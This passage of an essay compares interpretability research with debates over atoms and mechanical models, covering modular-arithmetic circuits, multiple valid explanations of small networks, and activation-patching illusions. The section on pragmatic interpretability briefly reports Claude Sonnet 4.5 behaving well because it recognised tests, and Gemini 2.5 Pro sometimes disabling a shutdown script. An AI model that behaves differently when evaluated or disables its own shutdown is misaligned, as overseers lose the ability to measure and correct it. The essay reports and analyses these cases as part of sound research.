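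This is a strong case by the standards of the debate about atoms. The same five frequencies appear in the output weights and in the results of the deletions, and the input weights contain those five and only one other of significant size. These frequencies are a property of the network's inner workings, not only of its answers. The agreement is less impressive than Perrin's because later layers depend on what the input weights supply. The ten directions also meet Harding's conditions of information and use. Deletions cannot test for misrepresentation, which would require replacing the values for one sum with those for another and checking that the network gives the answer to the second sum.

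*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures relies on the same trigonometric identities. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a different learning rule spreads the computation over more frequencies. The number of frequencies therefore seems to depend on how a network is trained, while the use of waves is more general.

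### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks made the case look less secure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59. Networks with normal attention seemed to use the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Networks with constant attention, which always draws equally on both numbers, also placed the numbers on a circle and got every sum right, but they seemed to use a different method, called the Pizza.

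The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour dial, this point is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Neurons can do the doubling roughly with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The Clock has to multiply its inputs instead. The two methods give these scores:

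Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3, which makes all the scores smaller but leaves their order unchanged. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their halfway point is the centre. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 therefore get the same scores, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

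Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. They also used the fact that the Pizza method only adds its two inputs together, so a small change to either input should affect the scores in the same way.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of changing either input (maximum 100%) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Share of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains when a − b is fixed (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
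| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With constant attention and one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the Clock might have accepted that fit and described a mechanism the network did not have. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for realism unless researchers have also tested competing explanations.

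The result is compatible with realism, since two networks can have different mechanisms, just as two clocks can. But many of the networks were even harder to describe. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles.

### Later corrections

Two papers from 2025 disputed the contrast between Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, though less sharply than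 a remainder would, and the output favours the candidate that the groups share. On this description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, even if they pick out the groups differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded two of the original trained networks and examined the signals that reach the neurons after attention. The signals filled a disc in both networks, as the Pizza account predicts, whereas the Clock account predicts a circle in the network with normal attention. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

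The large difference between the scores of 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured still needs an explanation. The two kinds of network may have the same kind of representation but use it differently. But the disc is direct evidence about an intermediate step, so it should count for more than a pattern in the outputs when judging that step.

How can a network that only adds waves together end up with the products in step 2? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks without attention on sums that wrap around at 23. Each neuron has one frequency and a phase φ, which shifts its wave to the left or right. The algebra is short for neurons that square their input. Such a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), squares it, and supports each candidate c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases of many neurons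 are evenly spread, most terms cancel, and the average score is

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

The first term is the score from step 3. The other two terms wrongly favour 2a and 2b. When a and b differ, the correct answer totals 5.25 across all 11 frequencies and the two wrong ones total about 2.4 each, so the network still chooses correctly. No single neuron computes the answer, and He and colleagues compare the process to a majority vote. Their networks with ordinary neurons, which do not square their input, had the same pattern of frequencies and phases.

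The 2023 explanation by Nanda and colleagues is therefore partly confirmed. The frequencies, the circles and the final scores have held up well, but the middle step has held up less well, at least in the version where attention multiplies the two inputs, since the neurons seem able to multiply them themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the explanation as an example of explanatory faithfulness, which is mainly about the steps in the middle.

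Realists can fairly reply that researchers found the problem by looking inside the networks. The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answers, yet evidence could favor one over the other, as we would expect if there is a fact about which steps a network takes. The reply is convincing for networks this small. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to explain one layer that does one task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some other explanations match the network less well layer by layer, and that substituting them for part of its computation noticeably changes its performance.

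## Many explanations that fit the same network

Researchers had only two explanations to compare, the Clock and the Pizza, and could tell them apart because they make different predictions about what happens inside a network. But physicists of Maxwell's time knew that a mechanical explanation can have infinitely many rivals, and researchers have recently found something similar in very small networks.

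### Why one mechanism implies infinitely many

In 1873 Maxwell said that his earlier model of vortices and idle wheels proved only that one can imagine a mechanism equivalent to the real connection between the parts of an electromagnetic field. He wrote that the problem of finding such a mechanism "always admits of an infinite number of solutions", some clumsier than others.

Poincaré, in *Électricité et optique* (1890), supplied an argument for this. In outline, it has three steps:

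1. List the quantities that experiments can measure, such as the charge on a capacitor, and call them q.
2. Find a potential energy U that depends only on q, and a kinetic energy T that depends on q and its rate of change q′. They must give the observed laws through Lagrange's equations, which derive a mechanical system's motion from its energies:
   d/dt(∂T/∂q′) − ∂T/∂q = −∂U/∂q
3. Invent hidden particles. Choose their masses, and a rule that gives their positions for each value of q, so that their kinetic energies always add up to T.

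The third step allows any number of particles, so there are always infinitely many ways to complete it. The laws for q depend only on T and U, so every choice predicts the same measurements.

The 1 kg weight on a spring shows how this works. If x is its displacement, its potential energy is 2x² and its kinetic energy is ½x′². Suppose an experimenter can measure x but cannot see what is moving. If hidden bodies with masses m₁, m₂ and so on move r₁, r₂ and so on times as far as x, they have the right kinetic energy whenever

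m₁r₁² + m₂r₂² + … = 1

The 1 kg weight satisfies this with r₁ = 1. So does a 10-gram body geared to move ten times as far, since 0.01 × 10² = 1. A pair of bodies also works if one weighs 0.5 kg and moves as far as x, and the other weighs 0.125 kg and moves twice as far, since 0.5 + 0.125 × 2² = 1. If x stands for charge, all three are also mechanical explanations of the coil and capacitor.

Poincaré concluded in *Science and Hypothesis* that if a phenomenon has one mechanical explanation, "there must be an unlimited number". He thought the history of physics confirmed this. Augustin Fresnel held that light vibrates at right angles to its plane of polarisation, while Franz Neumann held that it vibrates parallel to it. Physicists looked for an experiment to decide between them but found none. Some physicists thought that an uncharged body contains equal amounts of two electric fluids, and others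 that it contains a normal amount of one. Both theories predicted the same forces between charged bodies.

Poincaré thought the choice between such explanations was largely a matter of personal judgement, although everyone would reject some as bizarre and prefer others for their simplicity. He admired Maxwell for declining to choose and showing what they must all have in common. In his lectures, Poincaré taught two complete but different theories of electrostatics so that students could see what they shared, and he warned that neither described how things really are.

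Like Hertz's result about dynamical models, the argument holds only while the list of measurable quantities stays the same. The dispute over electric fluids, for example, changed once physicists could study electrons, which carry the current in a metal while the positive charges stay in place.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can fix its value uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues extended the term to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), and asked whether the usual interpretability tests leave only one explanation of a network's behaviour. They point out that researchers tend to assume there is only one when they write of "the curve circuit" or say they "discover the circuit".

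Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They tried two ways of explaining the network. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret its neurons, and the other is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the activations.

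| What they looked for | What it had to do | How many they found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | give every correct answer with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | match each neuron's activations to the output of a gate | 45,543, or 535.8 per circuit |
| Alignments with two candidate algorithms | predict the result of every interchange intervention | 159 |

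Both candidate algorithms had perfect alignments. In all, the network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

A single neuron can have several readings because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In a second XOR network of the same size, one neuron's activations fall into three ranges, depending on whether zero, one or two of the inputs are 1. A dividing line at 0.321 separates the first range from the other two, so the neuron seems to compute whether both inputs are 0. A line at −0.003 separates the third range from the other two, so the neuron seems to compute whether at least one input is 0. The labels of later neurons depend on this choice, and the circuit that contains this neuron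 has 24 complete readings.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one alignment. These counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the network's components.

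Training a network on more logic gates at once, by contrast, significantly reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer spare neurons. The number fell as the gates rose from one to four, and then stopped changing significantly. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

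Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons each. They could not list all its circuits, so they searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

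It is hard to know what these numbers imply for a language network. Its many more neurons should increase the number of explanations that fit, but the many more things it has to do should reduce it. XOR is also an unusually easy test, since an explanation has to be right on only four combinations of inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks may behave differently, but reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should show why.

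### Different circuits in larger networks

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language network, but they can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) for five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The networks had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the right answer is D.

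The method, called ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It gives the receiving component the value that the sender would have had on a scrambled text, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and on a mixed control set. They ran each of these five conditions three times in each of five networks, which produced 75 circuits.

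The circuits looked different. In the largest network, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 36.6 percent of the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5 percent. One might conclude that the network copies rare and common words in different ways, but several results suggest otherwise:

- Connections that appeared for only one condition also helped on the others. The improvement there was 81 to 97 percent of the improvement on their own condition.
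- A core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in the four larger networks.
- The connections common to all five conditions included a known copying mechanism. Some attention heads record which token came just before each token, and others use these records to find the earlier match and copy what followed it.

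Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". To check that they could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to copy from the text when they saw one cue and to answer from a memorised table when they saw another. By deleting groups of components, they confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules. In those networks, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. In a second experiment, where the Pythia networks had to choose between "is" and "are", they again found different circuits that worked almost equally well across word frequencies.

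Another of their results is weaker than it seems. They copied residual-stream activations between runs on rare words and runs on common words, and in the four larger networks the output followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time. But the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one network, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the network stores answers about rare and common words in the same form, but it is much weaker evidence about how the network finds those answers.

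Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the task the same and tried different combinations of seven settings for the circuit-discovery method. In the task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The settings included how to replace deleted activations, how to measure a circuit's success and how small a circuit should be. Every option for these settings came from a published implementation.

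Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the layers that contain most of it. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. Early layers dominated in 47.9 percent of the statements and late layers in 43.6 percent.

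Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements still differed about the layers in 27.1 percent of cases. For random circuits the figure was 38.2 percent, so the discovered circuits do contain some information about the network. Even with one agreed way to measure success, the full statements would still differ in 59.4 percent of cases.

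### Where the two studies conflict

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery methods pick one of many circuits that do the same job. Mahale tests this idea and rejects it, arguing that circuits that did the same job would succeed and fail on the same examples.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | how common the words are | settings of the discovery method |
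| Circuits compared | 75 for copying | 7,561 |
| Connections shared by two circuits | 37 to 79 percent on average, depending on the network | 4 percent for the median pair |
| Agreement about which examples are right | 78 to 93 percent in the four larger networks | 60 percent |

Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate circuits will usually agree by both being right. Mahale therefore also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means two circuits agree no more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 means they always agree.

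The same correction would probably weaken the figures for the Pythia networks. In the four larger networks, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88 to 96 percent. Two circuits that are each 88 percent accurate and make unrelated mistakes agree on 0.88² + 0.12² of the examples, or about 79 percent, and at 96 percent accuracy they agree on about 92 percent. The observed agreement of 78 to 93 percent is almost exactly what unrelated mistakes would produce. On this measure, the two studies may not conflict.

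They do disagree about what the results imply. Mahale infers from the low kappa that the circuits are not interchangeable. This is right if "interchangeable" means giving the same answer to each example, but it does not follow that the circuits use different mechanisms. The settings include different ways of replacing deleted activations, which could make the same mechanism fail on different examples.

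The two studies also accepted very different circuits. About a third of Mahale's circuits contain only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuit accuracy was as low as 51 percent at some sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits in the four larger Pythia networks all kept at least 80 percent of the network's accuracy. Mahale found circuits with methods that estimate each connection's importance separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not rely on such methods because the resulting connections may not form a working circuit. When the team tried one such method on the larger networks, with circuits the same size as ACDC's, it recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the original accuracy.

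These differences do not explain away Mahale's result, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. But the claim that different circuits share one mechanism is well supported only for one discovery method with fixed settings. Transfer tests on those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well would show whether the claim holds more widely.

### From many explanations to mere models

One can turn these findings into an argument that interpretability explanations are only mechanical models:

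1. Many explanations pass the same tests on the same network.
2. They disagree about which parts do what, so at most one of them is true of the network.
3. The tests give no reason to choose one over the others.
4. Nobody should claim that a system contains something if the evidence supports rival claims equally well.

Therefore, researchers should not present any of these explanations as a claim about the network's real constitution.

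The argument is about what researchers are entitled to say. A network might have a single mechanism even if the tests could not pick it out. The conclusion also depends on the tests researchers have run so far, and new ones could change it, just as new experiments eventually settled the dispute over whether atoms exist.

Researchers can read and change any activation in a network, whereas nobody could do this to the ether. This is a good answer to Poincaré, whose argument needs hidden bodies that experiments cannot reach. But Méloux and colleagues had complete access to the XOR network and still found 45,702 explanations. These differ in which neurons they leave out and how they label the rest, not in any claim about something hidden. Complete access gives researchers one true record of a network's computation, which they can still summarise in many ways.

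Some of those summaries are compatible, which weakens the second premise. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR on its own, so all 85 claims that "these neurons are enough" can be true at once. A conflict arises only if someone says that one of the circuits is *the* circuit the network uses. The test cannot support that claim, because it removes the other neurons, which are all present in an ordinary run.

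Other rivals turn out to be the same mechanism with different labels. In the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found perfect alignments for four of them. The simplest two are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The second formula uses the opposites of the two intermediate values in the first, and its alignments use exactly the same neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and each repeats a step unnecessarily. The 12 alignments listed for the four formulas are therefore only six. These six differ mostly in location, since either of two neurons can stand for "A or B", perhaps because the network computes it twice.

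This objection also works well for the copying circuits in the Pythia networks, which share a core that does nearly all of the copying. But a researcher who says that two circuits are the same mechanism can't also claim that the connections found in only one of them are essential to that mechanism. The researcher can only make claims about what the circuits have in common, which is also what Poincaré thought physicists should take from Maxwell. The common part can still be real. Maxwell expected many mechanisms to fit the magnetic field but still thought that something in it rotates.

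Realists can also reply that better tests will remove most of the rivals. Some evidence supports this, since 52 of the 56 formulas failed in the second XOR network. The 45,543 circuit readings of the first network had passed an easier test, which only compared labels with activations, without changing anything. Relaxing a test even slightly can change the result. In the Pythia networks, the connections common to all five conditions were 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate when researchers also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components.

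The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they already have perfect scores on interchange interventions, so more interventions of the same kind would not separate them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. This would probably exclude many alignments, but they did not test it. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a different one. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a network was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so competing explanations may also be rarer when a network is confident.

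None of these replies yet deals with Mahale's result. The circuits differ in more than their labels, and nobody has shown that they share a core. Requiring everyone to use the same settings would make the reports agree, but agreement by convention is not evidence about the network. The case for atoms was strong partly because Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number varied only slightly between methods. In GPT-2 small, changing the settings can move the reported mechanism from the early layers to the late ones. Perrin could also explain why Svedberg's method had produced waves that were not there. Until someone can similarly explain which settings give misleading results and why, neither report is good evidence of where GPT-2 small does this task.

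## The case for asking only for prediction and control

Someone who only wants to predict and change GPT-2 small's behaviour may not care which parts of the network produce it. Instrumentalists judge an explanation as a tool, by whether it works rather than whether its parts exist. Méloux and colleagues mention this view as a possible response to their own results. Researchers could require only that an explanation predict a network's behaviour or help people change it.

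### Van Fraassen's general position

Van Fraassen's doubts about the usual reading of Perrin come from a position he set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that what they say about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, but does not require believing in its unobservable parts.

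Unlike a strict instrumentalist, van Fraassen takes theories literally. He reads a theory of electrons as a claim that electrons exist, which is either true or false. He allows scientists to believe it but thinks science doesn't require them to. Accepting any theory means going beyond the data, but in his view taking that risk is no reason to take the larger one of believing the theory is true.

Realists reply that only a true theory can explain what we observe. Van Fraassen answers that an explanation answers a particular question, and that a false theory can supply a good answer. Newton's theory of gravity explains the tides, for example, although physicists no longer think it is true. Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on the question. In the *Lion King* riddle, the group of 18 neurons may help explain why the network answered "Scar" rather than "Simba", but not why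 it gave a name rather than refusing to answer.

Van Fraassen also replies to Putnam's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well whether or not they are true.

### What is observable in a network

Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can perceive with their unaided senses. In his view, a biologist with a microscope sees an image, not a cell. By this standard, nobody observes an activation, because researchers see only the numbers a computer displays.

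The activation values displayed to a researcher are observable, and van Fraassen requires a theory to fit measurement reports. An empirically adequate explanation of a network would therefore have to match every activation anyone reads and the result of every intervention anyone performs. This is a much stricter requirement than behavioural faithfulness, and comes close to what realists call explanatory faithfulness.

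So an instrumentalist has less to be agnostic about with neural networks than with atoms, but can still decline to say which neurons form a single part, or whether a label such as "Texas" describes what those neurons do. Van Fraassen is cautious about claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, because their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. This caution matters less for neural networks, because researchers can specify exactly what they hold fixed and then run the network.

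### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choosing a "proxy task" (a measurable problem on current networks that stands in for the larger one), and trying the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He was also the first author of the modular addition study that gives realists their best case.

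The team was disappointed with progress towards full understanding, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned items. Researchers had reduced the error in these reconstructions, but the team found it hard to say how much a smaller error mattered. Networks also tend to compensate when someone deletes a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.

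The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the AI company Anthropic. The network's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, largely because the network had become better at recognising tests. The researchers found a direction for "this is a test" by comparing the network's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did not work better, and the researchers did not need a full account of how the network recognises tests.

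But the 8 percent figure is useful only if the subtraction removed the network's recognition of tests. If the direction also carried something about bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misconduct it seemed to reveal. The team mentions this possibility in a footnote and doubts that it happened. Ruling it out requires knowing what the direction does inside the network, so even this example depends on a limited claim about mechanism.

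Another example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* did not require looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The team read the network's written reasoning, which seemed to show confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the network always complied.

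The team thinks networks have some "legible structure" that drives their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance and that it is willing to leave unexplained. It also allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a network. In van Fraassen's terms, the team's members believe more about networks than their standard of success requires.

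### Objections to the pragmatic approach

One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and feared that demanding results would discourage important discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true, but thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than it should. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the work that survives will be work that beats simpler methods on a task rather than work that produces understanding. Both objections are about how to organise research, so someone could accept them and still think that a successful explanation is only a tool.

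*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the announcement, bears more directly on instrumentalism. It defends the aim of fully understanding networks, partly because knowing the mechanism helps when behaviour alone cannot distinguish two hypotheses. Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this well, since a network that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same score as one that behaves well regardless.

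### Control through a dormant pathway

An intervention can give perfect control and still be a poor guide to how a network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have the activations

h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, because nothing reads it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

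Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants it to behave as if the input were 5:

1. The two inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. The researcher patches only the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. The amount of activation along v is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second.
3. To replace the first amount with the second, the researcher adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the activations of the first run. This gives (3, 2, 1).
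4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The intervention works perfectly, although h₃ still has the value 1. It uses h₁, which differs between the runs but cannot affect the output, to switch on h₂, which can affect it. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" because it would be easy to conclude that the network stores its input along v.

They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Mahale later used. Using a computer search, they found a direction in one MLP layer, and another in the residual stream, that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the network prefers the wrong name on average.

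| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The effect in the MLP layer depends mostly on a part of the direction that does not itself affect later layers, and it disappears when the whole layer is patched. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests the effect has little to do with what the layer learned.

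### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test in the table's second row would also condemn h₃, the neuron that everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

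The first part cannot affect the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues patch only the second part and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

Their result depends on a detail. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and the second part is shorter than that. They expect rescaling it to strengthen their point, but it actually brings the output back to 5. The same calculation for the disputed direction v gives the following outputs:

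| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| v | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass with rescaling, but h₃ does worse than v without it. The test is therefore not useful in this small network, where only one direction can reach the output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions can reach the output. There, the residual-stream direction passed and the MLP direction did not.

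Wu and colleagues also point out that one can describe the copying network differently. If h₁ and h₂ are replaced by their sum and difference, suitably scaled, the network computes

x − x + x

Patching v changes only the first x, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description v carries a real copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but think it unlikely for GPT-2, because similar pairs of cancelling signals would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts. This seems right, especially given the result with random weights, although they admit they have no definition of a true explanation.

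A simpler objection is that the MLP direction had little effect. It changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual-stream direction, and Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part that shifts the model halfway toward the other answer still matters. Even so, an instrumentalist could reject the MLP direction simply because it gives too little control over GPT-2's answers.

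That answer is not available for the copying network, where v and h₃ control the output equally well. Wu and colleagues concede that causal abstraction "cannot determine structural equivalence between objects", so a perfect score on interventions does not settle which description is right. Even an instrumentalist who wants only control has a reason to ask which pathway the network uses, because further training can make one of the interventions fail. Suppose it removes the connection from the input to h₁. The network still copies its input, because nothing reads h₁. Patching h₃ still changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching v now leaves it at 1, because control through v relied on a correlation that the network did not need.

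### The argument from new inputs

Networks also receive inputs unlike any that researchers have tested. Realists argue that an explanation fitted to some inputs may match them by luck, and that we have reason to expect it to hold on others only if it correctly describes the mechanism.

Van Fraassen has to take this seriously, because an empirically adequate theory must be right about observable events that nobody has observed yet. The philosopher Gideon Rosen notes that our evidence fits two hypotheses equally well: that a theory is right about everything observable, and that it is right about everything observed so far. The survival of the best theories doesn't favor either hypothesis, since those theories have survived only past tests.

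A true account of the mechanism doesn't guarantee correct predictions on new inputs either, because the network might handle them differently. But researchers can use the account to check whether the same mechanism is still at work. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such checks are useful by trying to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, would answer correctly.

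In one task, the network had to determine whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had proposed an algorithm that compares the price with each limit, and Huang and colleagues located the results of these comparisons in Llama's activations. They transplanted one of these results from a new input into runs on inputs the network was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the answer changed as it should under the algorithm. If it did, they predicted that the network would also answer the new input correctly. They then changed the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, which lowered the network's accuracy from 96 to 91 percent.

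The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence in its first words | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| A probe where the network represents the comparison | 0.955 | 0.693 |
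| Transplanting the comparison | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes were better on familiar inputs and much worse on new ones. Testing how the network used the value helped a lot, while reading from the right place helped only a little. Transplanting did best in eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks.

The advantage is smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where the questions share little except their format, the causal methods did not beat the network's own confidence overall. Some early activations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

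The Google DeepMind team expected probes built from sparse autoencoders' more readable units to hold up better on new inputs, but they mostly did not. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a unit can be easy to read without the network using it. Together, the two results suggest that performance on new inputs depends on whether the network uses a variable, not on whether people can understand it.

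An instrumentalist can accept this and look for such variables simply because they predict better. But the search requires finding out what the network uses, so the instrumentalist has to investigate part of its mechanism. However, Huang and colleagues found their variables with interchange interventions, which can succeed under more than one description of the same network. Their results are good evidence that Llama compares the price with the limits, but they don't show whether the direction that carries the comparison is a distinct part of the network.

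## Whether features belong to the network or to the method

Svedberg saw waves in the motion of his grains because of how he had set up his apparatus. A researcher who finds a direction for "Texas" in a network's activations could similarly be seeing a product of the method, since some methods might produce a list of directions from almost any numbers. The test, as with Perrin's molecules, is whether methods with different weaknesses find the same features. A good method should also produce no features when there are none to find.

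Most of the directions in dispute come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers designed to undo superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A later layer reads out a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, which the network can remove by replacing negative numbers with zero, as many neurons already do.

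| Features present | Activations | Readouts | With negatives cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, halves the strength of each when two are present, and fails completely when three are. It therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, because most texts mention neither the Golden Gate Bridge nor the fourth Gospel, and very few mention both.

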